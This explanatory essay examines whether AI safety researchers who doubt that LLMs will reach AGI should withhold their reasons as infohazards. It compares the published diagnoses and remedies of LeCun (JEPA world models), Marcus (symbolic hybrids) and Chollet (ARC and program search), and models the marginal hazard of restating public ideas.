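# What a safety researcher's silence about the limits of language models withholds when prominent skeptics already speak

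## Why would a safety researcher keep quiet about what language models lack?

Large language models (LLMs) are the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many AI researchers expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Others think LLMs lack something that more scale and training will never supply. The best-known skeptics explain why in public interviews, papers and posts. They include Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of reasoning tests.

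Some of the doubters work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, and a few of those will not give their reasons. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, wrote that LLMs would stop short of "transformative AI", his term for AI that would radically change the world. He then declined to argue the point, calling it "difficult for me to discuss publicly thanks to infohazard issues". (An infohazard is, roughly, information that does harm by spreading.)

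Byrnes explained in a footnote why he keeps quiet about his ideas on what powerful AI requires and where LLMs fall short. Nobody loses anything if he keeps wrong ideas to himself, but spreading correct ones could bring transformative AI marginally sooner, which he thinks is worse. He granted that spreading them would also do some good, but judged that the harm mostly outweighs it. Two commenters on the post were similarly reticent. One shared his doubts but did not want to say much about them; the other named a difference between LLMs and full AGI but withheld further details as "probably not best discussed in public". When Byrnes returned to the post in June 2026, he stood by it, except for the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines improve every year and will never take over the world, and that LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things while always staying bad at others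 that matter more.

### LLMs, diagnoses and remedies

An LLM is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that govern how signals pass through the network. Training changes these weights, but using the model mostly doesn't. Manning's *Misconceptions, Limits, and Eminent Abilities of LLMs*, a textbook chapter, describes LLMs as static predictors and lists continual self-improvement as a misconception about them.

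The model can read during a conversation, but reading doesn't change its weights. A user can paste a manual into its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, and get sensible answers about it. When the window is cleared, the model no longer has the manual. Researchers call the ability to pick up lasting knowledge and skills during use "continual learning", and LLMs mostly lack it.

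People have different standards for what counts as AGI. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, uses a high one, under which an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. He expects that LLMs will never be able to do this.

A diagnosis, in what follows, is a claim about what current AI systems lack and why. A remedy is a proposal for supplying it. Either can be vague or precise, and since the whole dispute turns on how precise, it helps to have a scale. Memory makes a convenient example:

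1. Saying that a gap exists: "LLMs will not reach AGI."
2. Naming the missing ability: "They cannot learn on the job."
3. Explaining the cause: "Their weights stay fixed after release, so whatever they pick up in the context window disappears with it."
4. Proposing a type of remedy: "Keep updating the weights during use."
5. Building and testing a method: a particular update rule, with code and results.

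Levels 1 to 3 concern diagnosis, and levels 4 and 5 concern remedy. Very few safety-motivated skeptics are silent at every level. Byrnes, for example, states level 1 flatly, writing that LLMs will not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", but says he won't argue for the claim there.

### The argument for silence

Laid out in steps, the case for keeping quiet rests on four premises:

1. LLMs will not reach AGI.
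2. AI developers are therefore spending much of their effort on the wrong approach.
3. A correct diagnosis, once published, would redirect some of that effort towards an approach that works.
4. AGI would then arrive earlier, leaving less time for the safety work that has to come first.

People dispute each of these four claims, but if all of them hold, publishing a correct diagnosis does harm, and its author should withhold it unless the benefits outweigh that harm.

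Byrnes guesses that over 95% of the people working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, though many would concede, if asked, that the algorithms might change on the way. The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini is more open about his uncertainty. His *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) argued that nobody can point to a clear limit and that the current approach had shown no sign of slowing down. The claim "LLMs will not reach AGI" is also ambiguous. One reader of Byrnes's 2023 post separated three versions: that today's exact design will fail however large it grows, that its network architecture will fail if it learns only from text prediction, and that any language model with that architecture will fail. These versions point developers in quite different directions,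 so a skeptic who states only the general claim tells them less than it seems.

It is harder for outsiders to judge whether developers are neglecting the right approach. The big AI companies employ world-class researchers and hold unpublished results well ahead of the public ones. On one view, they have already tested anything an outsider can think of or assigned a team to it. On LessWrong, the web forum where much of this argument takes place, defenders of silence reply that a large organisation can fully pursue only a limited number of research directions, that researchers follow fashion in judging which ones look promising, and that specialists focus too narrowly.

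Premise 3 also rests on that reply. One more well-argued post won't convert an engineer at an AI company who has already heard that LLMs need long-term memory, along with dozens of other complaints about them. But it might move memory slightly up her list, and enough such posts could shift what a company works on. On this reasoning, even publishing the bare sentence "LLMs don't scale to AGI" may be unwise if it is true and the case for it is good enough to persuade the people trying to build AGI. Nor can a writer take comfort in the chance that a post will be wrong or unread, because it is hardly worth writing unless it is right and people notice, which is also when it could do damage. Obscurity also protects less than it used to, because a company can now have an LLM search old forum posts for ideas everybody missed.

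One step in this argument looks weak. Safety researchers think the companies are badly wrong about the danger of AGI, and some infer from this that safety researchers understand minds better, and so have better ideas about how to build one. But a person can be right that a bridge will fall without knowing how to build a longer one. The inference gives researchers a reason to check their ideas before posting them, but not much reason to assume the ideas are valuable.

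On premise 4, Byrnes concedes that many AI researchers count an earlier arrival as a benefit. He thinks alignment work is making progress but is nowhere near ready, so later is better, other things being equal. He is unusually worried about ideas in particular because he expects AGI to come from a new kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, which he guesses could train from scratch to human level on something like a single gaming graphics card. He estimates that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would take this approach from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence. By contrast, he reads *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress built around LLMs, as putting millions of person-years into the same stretch. If he is right, AGI is held up by a missing insight rather than by a shortage of chips or engineers. Someone who expects AGI to need an enormous data centre has far less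 reason to fear that a blog post will speed it up.

This picture also changes which readers are dangerous. Byrnes thinks progress toward AGI will come from researchers who play with small models and publish openly, and he complains that they already use public campaigns against LLMs to advertise their own work. These researchers already believe that LLMs are a dead end, so levels 1 and 2 would teach them nothing new, but a correct level 3 might teach them a great deal.

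He also avoids arguing because he might be wrong, and he does not want to discourage people from preparing for the possibility that LLMs do scale to superintelligence.

A researcher can share most of these premises and publish anyway. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicted that LLMs would become useful tools without ever becoming AGI, and that somebody would find a different and possibly transformative approach, probably in the 2030s. In a later post, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, he argued much the same about current AI methods and admitted that he had debated whether to post at all. He hesitated because alarm about current AI might help to push through regulation he would like to see, and because shaking the companies' belief that they are on the right track might send them looking for new ideas. He decided to "err on the side of candor". Several replies disputed his premise.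 One commenter asked whether a recent mathematical result, which had taken thousands of AI agents working in parallel, already showed LLMs acquiring some competence at long-term strategy.

### The case for publishing almost nothing

Some people on LessWrong want people to keep quiet about much more. They consider nearly every idea about AI a potential exfohazard, meaning information that is harmless to the person who holds it but harmful if others learn it. An earlier post by Ruthenis, "Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models" (December 2023), asks writers to consider dangers they may not believe in themselves.

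The wider case for silence is that building a safe superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, and far more people, with far more money, are attempting the easier task. An idea that helps both groups equally therefore helps the wrong group finish first. On this view, a researcher should publish a post only if it helps alignment more than it helps capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, and almost no post meets that test. Alignment researchers who trust one another should share ideas only in private, and anyone without such a channel should keep their ideas to themselves.

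When critics say that the ideas are already public, holders of this view reply that publicity is a matter of degree. If an idea is 85% of the way to being widely known, a person can still decline to push it to 87%, and many researchers have never paid proper attention to ideas that are easy to find. Critics also say that one person's restraint makes no difference. Holders of this view reply that the overall risk is the sum of many small contributions, so whether an act raises or lowers the risk matters far more than by how much.

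That last rule fails when a post does both good and harm, because nobody can tell whether the net effect is good or bad without estimating the size of each. Critics on the forum also objected that useful capability ideas are hard to come by. Researchers in the field ignore most high-level ideas, they said, because there are far too many and it is hard to know which are correct. Outsiders also tend to overrate how new their insights are, since so much of the leading work is secret. If the critics are right, disclosures at levels 1 to 3 do little harm without evidence, and the danger begins with the experiment that shows one diagnosis to be true.

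### How a known idea can still do harm

The vocabulary for this comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, he defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it (Bostrom, 2011). He sorted these hazards partly by what spreads, and three of his types are relevant to LLMs.

A data hazard is specific information that could help someone do harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can create risk without such detail. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea that is already public. Bostrom reasons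 that a person looking for ways to do harm has a huge number of options to search through, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search. Poisoning Tylenol capsules, for example, was feasible for years before publicity brought a rush of cases.

A working method, level 5 on the scale, is closest to what Bostrom calls a data hazard. An explanation of the cause, or a type of remedy, would be an idea hazard if it were new. Repeating what LeCun has said many times could only be an attention hazard. These categories fit loosely, because most of Bostrom's examples involve an enemy who means harm, whereas AI developers mostly believe they are doing good. But a careless or mistaken developer can use a hint as well as an enemy can.

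Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression backfires, because someone who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable and search harder for it. A researcher who announces that he has important views about the limits of LLMs but will not share them runs a small risk of causing this.

### "The diagnosis is already public"

The simplest objection to the silence is that it comes too late. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, once compiled a guide to the literature on information hazards. According to the advice it gathered, a researcher should consider how potent the information is, meaning how large an effect it could have, and how "counterfactually rare" it is, meaning how many other people already have it or soon will. When rarity is low, the researcher should worry about what people do with the information and stop trying to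 contain it. One work in the guide even claims that discussing public knowledge poses no hazard. Florian Dorner, who annotated the guide, thought this too hasty because knowledge can be public to different degrees, and a blanket rule makes it easy to excuse a disclosure by calling the information public in some narrow sense.

If Byrnes is right about how AGI will arrive, a correct diagnosis of what LLMs lack is among the most powerful information there is. But it may not be rare, because LeCun, Marcus and Chollet have spent years telling developers that LLMs are not enough, and why. A safety researcher therefore has good reason to keep quiet only if he knows something more specific than they have published, or has some reason to think that developers who dismissed those three would listen to him.

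## What have LeCun, Marcus and Chollet already published?

In interviews, LeCun, Marcus and Chollet tend to give short verdicts on LLMs, which reach level 1 or 2 on the scale of detail. In their much more detailed papers, each man names a missing ability, explains why current systems lack it and proposes a remedy. A team that included LeCun has built part of his. The three also contradict one another, so a claim can be specific enough to reach a high level and still be wrong.

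### LeCun: no model of the world

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving systems get enormous amounts of labelled data and millions of simulated trials and still drive less reliably. His explanation is that the teenager already has a world model, an internal representation that lets her predict what an action will do before she takes it, such as that she will skid if she takes a bend too fast.

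LeCun had two complaints about LLMs. An LLM turns everything into tokens from a fixed list and expresses uncertainty by giving each token on the list a probability of coming next. This works for text but not for video, because nobody can list every possible next frame, let alone assign each one a probability. He also thought LLMs could reason only in very limited ways, because they have no internal variables to adjust while comparing different readings of a situation or searching for the best course of action. He called it "essentially impossible" to give such a model a goal on the fly. That looks dated now that people routinely give LLM agents a goal in a sentence, though he could reply that the agents still aren't searching through predicted outcomes.

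So far this is level 3. His remedy is an architecture with six modules. Take a robot that has to clear a table:

- The perception module estimates the state of the room from the camera, including where the cups are.
- The world model fills in what the camera can't see and predicts what would follow from each possible action.
- The cost module rates each predicted state with a single number for "discomfort", where lower is better. The designers fix one part of it, covering things like damage to the robot. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
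- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- The short-term memory keeps the past, present and predicted states, along with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other five to the task, for example by making perception pick out the cups and ignore the curtains.

The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, looks again and replans. Control engineers have worked this way since the 1950s, but they usually write the predictive model themselves. LeCun wants the machine to learn it, mostly by watching. He also wants every module to be differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in one module's output would alter the final cost. The mathematics that trains neural networks could then also improve plans.

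LeCun was frank about the gaps in his design. He called the configurator, which has to break a complex task into subgoals, the "most mysterious" part, and he did not specify how it would do this. An engineer who tried to build the whole design in 2022 would have got stuck at turning "clear the table" into a list of smaller jobs. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, a commentary on the paper, was blunter, treating the configurator as a label for all the interactions LeCun would rather not think about. LeCun also described the workings of the short-term memory as somewhat fuzzy and left open whether the hierarchical version of his world model could learn from video at all.

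### Why a JEPA ignores the leaves

LeCun was most precise about the world model. One way to train such a model is to hide part of a video and have a network fill in the missing pixels. If the video shows a car passing some trees, the network has to predict the car's path, which is useful and fairly predictable. It also has to predict the position of every leaf, which is hard to predict and not useful.

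A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this by predicting a summary of the missing part. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the steps. Encoders turn one segment of video, x, and the next segment, y, into representations, which are long lists of numbers. A predictor then predicts y's representation from x's. The encoder can leave out the leaves, so the predictor doesn't need to predict where they are. Some uncertainty remains, such as whether the car will turn left or right. The predictor handles this with an extra input, called a latent variable, and varying it produces a range of plausible futures.

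If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every video, the predictor is always right but the system is useless. Researchers call this collapse. LeCun's proposal describes how to guard against it in enough detail for a competent engineer to start writing code. It uses four training criteria: x's representation should keep as much information about x as possible, y's should do the same for y, y's should be easy to predict from x's, and the latent variable should carry as little information as possible. A technique called VICReg enforces the first two by making each number in the representation vary from example to example and keeping the numbers as independent of one another as possible.

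Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) wrote and published the code for *V-JEPA 2*. They collected 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of footage, hid patches of each clip and trained a network to predict the representations of the hidden patches. They guarded against collapse differently from VICReg. The targets came from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights were a slow-moving average of the first one's, and training never adjusted the targets to suit the predictions. They also reported how much each change helped, which is the kind of information that separates level 5 from level 4. On the average of six recognition tests, ten times more video added 1.0 percentage point, enlarging the network from 300 million parameters to a billion added 1.5, and longer training added 0.8. Sharper and longer clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points, for an average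 of 88.2%.

To enable the system to plan, they then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. This network predicts how a given arm movement will change the next frame's representation. A person supplies a photograph of the goal. The system generates hundreds of candidate movements, predicts the result of each, and refines the ones that come closest to the goal's representation. The arm makes the chosen movement, and the process starts again.

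The team tried this on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. The arm always reached its target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and moved the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a competing model that learns by imitating demonstrations, grasped the cup in 15% of trials and the box in none, and it picked up and moved the cup in 15% and the box in 10%.

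A comparison with Cosmos, which generates video, bears more directly on LeCun's argument. In one lab, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed the pick-and-place task. The JEPA system took 16 seconds per action and succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. This supports the claim that predicting representations takes less computation. It is weaker evidence that the predictions are better, because Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many candidates at each step and there were only ten trials per task.

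Assran and colleagues listed other weaknesses. They moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. For pick-and-place, they also had to give the system photographs of the intermediate stages, first with the object in the gripper and then with it near its destination. People were therefore doing the job that LeCun had assigned to the configurator. V-JEPA 2 gives an engineer a working perception module and short-range world model, along with a simple planner, but makes no progress on the hardest part of the 2022 design.

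Others have extended this work. V-JEPA 2 scored its predictions only on the hidden patches, while version 2.1 also scores the visible ones, which gives finer detail about each part of the picture. *Human-JEPA* (2026) describes that change, alters one term in the formula and continues the training on pictures of people. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a JEPA end to end from pixels, and *LeVJEPA* (2026) aims to avoid the ad hoc tricks of earlier video training. Anyone pursuing LeCun's remedy can start from published code and a growing literature.

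### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

LeCun also argues that LLMs are less likely to be right the longer their answers get. He assumes that each token is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that one wrong token ruins the answer. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 500-token answer 0.7% of the time. With a lower error rate, the same decline happens at longer lengths. If e is 0.01%, a 500-token answer is right 95% of the time and a 10,000-token answer 37% of the time.

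*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which credits the argument to LeCun, attacks its assumptions. Most tokens are nearly determined by grammar and the preceding text, so their error rate falls towards zero as the text goes on. The risk is concentrated in a few key tokens where the model has a real choice. If an answer of n tokens has k key tokens with error rate a, and the rest have a much lower error rate b, the chance of getting everything right is (1 − a)^k × (1 − b)^(n − k). For a 500-token answer with ten key tokens, each wrong 1% of the time, and b treated as zero, that chance is 90%, where LeCun's formula gives 0.7%. How quickly reliability falls with length therefore depends on how fast the number of key tokens grows, which varies by task.

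The other reply is that an LLM can correct itself. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates LeCun's worry by pointing out that the model cannot take back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. The model indeed can't delete a token it has written, but it can write "that's wrong, try again" in the next sentence, and someone who wants the right answer to a sum doesn't mind failed attempts above it.

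Dropping the assumption of independence doesn't always help the LLM, though. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) looked at long multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a mistake earlier in the answer shouldn't affect it. Yet the models often got the last digit wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, and did better when the experimenters supplied the correct earlier digits. One possible explanation is that a model that detects errors in its own text makes more errors to match.

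*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how early errors make later ones more likely. If a step fails with probability q when every earlier step is correct, and c sets how much earlier errors raise that risk, then step t fails with probability about q(1 + c)^(t − 1). With q and c both at 1%, the hundredth step is 2.7 times as likely to fail as the first. The formula is only an intuition, and the paper does not fit q or c to data.

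The original argument therefore doesn't prove that LLMs have a ceiling. It is still a reason to expect trouble on long tasks where mistakes are hard to notice, but that problem isn't unique to LLMs. V-JEPA 2 also feeds its predictions back into itself, and Assran and colleagues report that its predictions get less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

### Marcus: no variables

Marcus made his diagnosis long before LLMs existed, in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), based on experiments he had published in 1998. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he illustrates it with a toy problem. A simple neural network is trained on binary numbers, each paired with itself, such as 0010 with 0010, 1000 with 1000 and 1010 with 1010. All the training numbers are even, so they end in 0. Given 1111, a person answers 1111, but the network typically answers 1110.

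The network has a separate output for each digit. In training, the right answer for the last digit was always 0, so that output learned to produce 0. Nothing in the network represents the idea "copy whatever is there", which would carry over from the first digit to the last. Adding layers or making them larger did not help. Marcus concluded that such networks are good at memorising examples and handling cases that lie among them, but poor at extending a rule to cases outside them.

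According to Marcus, the network lacks variables. In y = x + 2, x can stand for any number, and the rule holds even for numbers nobody has tried. Ordinary software relies on variables, instances (the particular values), bindings that tie a variable to a value, and operations that work on whatever value is bound. He thinks the human mind uses these too. In a 1999 study, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old babies who had heard patterns like "la ta ta" recognised the same pattern in entirely new syllables.

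An experiment supports this level 3 diagnosis, but it used a much simpler kind of network than an LLM, and Marcus notes that the results depend heavily on how the problem is set up. His evidence about language models came from GPT-2, a 2019 system. When told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Marcus attributed this to GPT-2 having no internal model of the scene and no way to update one as the story went on. That explanation may still be right about subtler failures, but GPT-2's errors are weak evidence of what a 2026 model gets wrong.

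His remedy has four steps:

1. Build hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the manipulation of symbols.
2. Give them large stores of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, such as the fact that liquid escapes from a broken bottle.
3. Have them reason with that knowledge.
4. Have them build cognitive models: structured records of people, things and events that they update as the situation changes.

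The fourth step is Marcus's version of a world model. He and LeCun both think AI needs one but disagree about what it should be made of. Marcus wants explicit structure and much built-in human knowledge. LeCun attributed to Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis the view that deep learning needs hard-wired machinery for symbols. He proposed instead to treat reasoning as a search for actions that score well on an objective, using smooth functions wherever possible. He conceded that this might not cover every kind of human reasoning.

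Marcus reaches level 4. He tells an engineer which family of designs to try and can point to working examples. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, combined a search through possible moves with neural networks that judged positions. OpenAI's robot hand for the Rubik's cube used a symbolic algorithm to work out the solution and a neural network to turn the cube. But other people built these systems, and each divides the work differently. None of them shows how a machine could acquire the right symbols for an open-ended world, and Marcus admits that operations over variables explain nothing about learning.

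He also points out a problem that anyone working on continual learning will face: when a neural network learns something new, the new associations can overwrite the old ones. Researchers have known about this since 1989 and call it catastrophic interference. The level 4 example given earlier, "Keep updating the weights during use", is therefore an old idea with a well-documented obstacle.

### Chollet: skill without the ability to acquire it

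Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by how well a system performs a task, because a developer can raise performance with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. On Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent.

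Chollet accuses the field of confusing the process of intelligence with its product. In his account, a person who plays chess well must have learned to, so their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. But the same skill in a machine is very little evidence of that ability, since its programmers may have done the learning.

He then built a test to match the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It consisted of 1,000 puzzles, made mostly by hand: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within three attempts.

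The puzzles use no language and no facts about the world. They require only knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate in people: that objects hold together and persist, that some things act as if they had goals, and how small numbers and basic geometry work. Since every puzzle has its own rule, practicing on some should help very little with the rest. At least one of three clever human testers solved each puzzle. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach the test, a claim that later scores have made outdated.

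One of the puzzles in the paper has a red object that moves towards a blue one. Cut down to a single row of cells, a puzzle like it might look as follows, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1:   R . . . B       becomes   . . . R B
Example 2:   . B . . R       becomes   . B R . .
Test:        B . R . . . .   becomes   ?
```

"Move red three cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both, and gives B R . . . . . for the test. Most people would see this in seconds. "Move red away from the nearest edge until something stops it" also fits both examples but sends red to the far right of the test row, so the examples alone don't determine which rule is correct. People choose the rule about touching because they see the two cells as objects, one moving towards the other, and this is the kind of prior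 knowledge Chollet wanted the test to draw on.

He also sketched how a machine might solve such puzzles. The developer first writes a small programming language whose commands express the basic ideas, such as "find the objects", "move until contact" and "count". For each puzzle, the machine generates many short programs in this language and keeps those that turn the example inputs into the example outputs. It ranks these programs, perhaps with a criterion learned from earlier solutions, and submits the answers of the top three. Chollet warned that the simplest program that fits the examples will often be the wrong one.

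With 50 commands, such a search has to cover more than 15 billion programs six commands long. Chollet has come to favour letting a neural network guide the search, much as an experienced player considers only a few of the legal moves. If the network can narrow the choice to five plausible commands at each step, about 15,600 programs remain, a millionth as many. The network guesses quickly but can be wrong, and running the program on the examples shows whether a guess was right. This is a hybrid of the sort Marcus recommends, with a much clearer division of labour.

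In the 2019 paper the solver is hypothetical, so Chollet's remedy stands at level 4. He had not written the language it would need either, and he called creating one that could express every solution critical to progress towards general AI. He did build and release the test, and other people have since built solvers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of that work, found that hybrids of program search and test-time adaptation (adjusting the system to each puzzle) did best but still did not generalise robustly from one version of ARC to the next. It also found some systems with similar scores whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold, which is the difference to look for under Chollet's definition.

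Chollet himself had listed the test's faults, including that each puzzle was scored only as right or wrong. He suggested letting the test-taker experiment and measuring how much feedback it needed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) does something similar, placing the system in an unfamiliar game-like environment and counting the moves it needs to solve it. To beat this newer test, an AI must on average be at least as efficient as humans in environments it hasn't seen before.

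LeCun, Marcus and Chollet are all specific, but each leaves a large problem unsolved. LeCun has no method for dividing a task into subgoals, Marcus has none for learning symbols from raw experience, and Chollet had no language broad enough for every puzzle. A safety researcher who knows something more specific than these public skeptics would have to be able to solve a problem that large, or know of a gap that all three have missed.

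| Person | Missing ability | Explanation | Remedy | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Predicting the results of actions and planning with those predictions | LLMs predict tokens from a fixed list, which suits text but not video, and they cannot search through imagined outcomes | Six modules built around a JEPA world model | 5 for the world model, 4 for the whole design |
| Marcus | Extending a rule beyond the training examples; keeping track of a changing situation | Neural networks fill in between examples and have no variables or explicit internal models | Hybrids of neural networks and symbols, with stored knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models | 4 |
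| Chollet | Learning new skills from a few examples | Developers buy skill with data and built-in knowledge, and ordinary tests reward them for it | Program search guided by a neural network | 4 for the remedy; he also built and released a test, ARC |

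## How much risk does one more statement of a public idea add?

Suppose a safety researcher has drafted a post arguing that LLMs will never reach AGI because their weights stay fixed after release. Many people have already argued this in public. Before posting it, she wants to know the marginal hazard, the extra harm she should expect from the post given everything already published. Nobody has measured this for any post about LLMs, but she can still split the hazard into parts and ask how big each would have to be for the post to matter.

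### Three numbers to multiply

She can start with counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much sooner AGI arrives because of her post than it would have arrived without it. On average,

expected acceleration = p × m × D

where

- p is the chance that her diagnosis is right;
- m is the chance that, if it is right, a capable team acts on it because of her post and would not have done so otherwise;
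- D is how much sooner AGI arrives if the team does.

All the values of p, m and D here are invented for illustration. If p is 20%, m is 1% and D is six months, the expected acceleration is about nine hours.

Both m and D are easy to overestimate. Suppose a company's engineers read the post and set up a group to work on continual learning. If they would have done so anyway, the post made no difference. D measures the arrival of AGI rather than a fix for one defect. If AGI also needs a way to break big tasks into subgoals, which LeCun's design lacks, solving memory six months early may just mean waiting six months longer for that.

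The formula also assigns no effect to a wrong diagnosis, which could delay AGI by leading a good team to spend a year on an approach that fails. With p at 20%, the diagnosis has an 80% chance of being wrong, so the formula may well overstate the acceleration.

Converting lost time into harm requires an estimate of what each hour does, and people disagree about whether the effect is harmful or beneficial. Suppose that losing a year of preparation would raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. Nine hours is about a thousandth of a year, so the post would raise that chance by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that comes to an average of 80,000 deaths. But someone who expects AGI to cure diseases would count the same nine hours as a benefit. It is therefore clearer to estimate the time first and let people apply their own view of how much harm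 or good an hour does.

### When twenty people have already said it

Most of the difficulty is in m. The simplest way to estimate it is to treat statements of the same diagnosis as substitutes. Imagine that a team has seen n earlier statements, all as good as the new one. Each had the same chance q of getting the team to act, whatever happened with the others. The new post makes a difference only if all the earlier ones failed and it succeeds, so

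m = q(1 − q)^n

With 20 earlier statements, a p of 20% and a D of six months, the results look like this:

| Chance that one statement persuades (q) | Chance that the new post makes the difference (m) | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 52 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8% | 7 hours |
| 4.8% | 1.8% | 16 hours |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2 hours |
| 50% | 0.00005% | 1.5 seconds |

The new post adds little risk if the argument is very persuasive, because one of the first twenty people to make it has almost certainly persuaded the team already. It also adds little if the argument is very unpersuasive, because the team has probably ignored all twenty and will probably ignore the next one too. The risk is highest when q = 1/(n + 1), which is 4.8% when n is 20. Even then, m is only 1.8%, and the expected acceleration is about 0.7 of a day. She doesn't know how persuasive the argument is, but this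 limit applies however persuasive it is. The limit is roughly 0.37 divided by the number of statements including hers, so it falls as more people speak and is about 0.4% after a hundred earlier statements.

The 1.8% limit holds only for a researcher who doesn't know whether the earlier statements worked. If she knows that all twenty failed, the factor (1 − q)^n drops out and m equals q. Twenty failures are strong evidence that q is low, but they don't prove it is below 1.8%, so a researcher who feels sure that developers have ignored LeCun and Marcus cannot use the limit to reassure herself. Suppose she began by thinking every value of q from 0 to 100% equally likely. After twenty failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next statement a 1 in 22 chance of success, or 4.5%, and the expected acceleration is 1.7 days. That starting assumption is generous, since few people would guess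 that an essay has an even chance of redirecting an AI company, and a more sceptical one would give a lower figure.

She also has to leave out of n any statement that the team never saw, because a public idea can still be new to them. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested how much this matters by commissioning experts to write articles on scientific topics missing from Wikipedia, then publishing a random half and holding back the rest. The wording of related journal articles later moved more towards the published articles than towards the unpublished ones. They estimated that Wikipedia influenced about one word in every 300. The experts were writing up science that was already known, so restating an idea can affect what scientists write.

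A newspaper strike provided similar evidence. UC San Diego described research on whether coverage in The New York Times draws scientists' attention to articles in the New England Journal of Medicine. During the strike, the Times staff kept marking articles as worth covering, but readers never saw the coverage. If the staff were merely good at spotting important work, the articles they marked then should have drawn extra citations anyway. Phillips, who discussed the findings, said the comparison ruled out that explanation, so the publicity itself had drawn the extra citations.

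Neither result gives much reason to worry about repeating LeCun's claim that LLMs need a world model. Both concern readers who might otherwise have missed the material, and it is hard to imagine an AI company where nobody has heard that claim. Changing a few words in a paper or adding a citation also takes much less effort than reassigning a team of engineers. Still, the evidence shows that repetition can have some effect, especially when the original was obscure.

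### A new claim with more detail

The number of earlier statements depends heavily on how specifically the idea is stated. Perhaps twenty people have told the team that LLMs lack memory, three have explained the same cause, and nobody has described the mechanism the researcher has in mind. For that mechanism, n is zero, the limit disappears, and m equals q.

If the new claim has a q of 5%, p stays at 20%, and D is a year, the expected acceleration is 3.7 days. I use a year for D because a detailed explanation might save a team more work. The result is more than five times the maximum for a twenty-first restatement under the table's assumptions.

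But a detailed claim can be wrong in more ways. "Something is wrong with how LLMs remember" may be true even if a particular account of the cause is false, and that account may be true even if the proposed remedy fails. Suppose the general claim has a 20% chance of being right, and each of two further details has a 50% chance if the claim before it is right. Then p, the chance that all three are right, is 5%, and the expected acceleration falls to 0.9 days, barely more than the 0.7 days for repeating what everybody has heard.

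Added detail therefore raises the risk only if it increases q × D by a larger factor than it reduces p. In this example, q × D would have to become more than four times as large. That might happen, because an engineer can't do much with "LLMs lack understanding" but can test a claim about a particular mechanism in an afternoon. She is therefore more likely to try it, and she loses little time if it fails.

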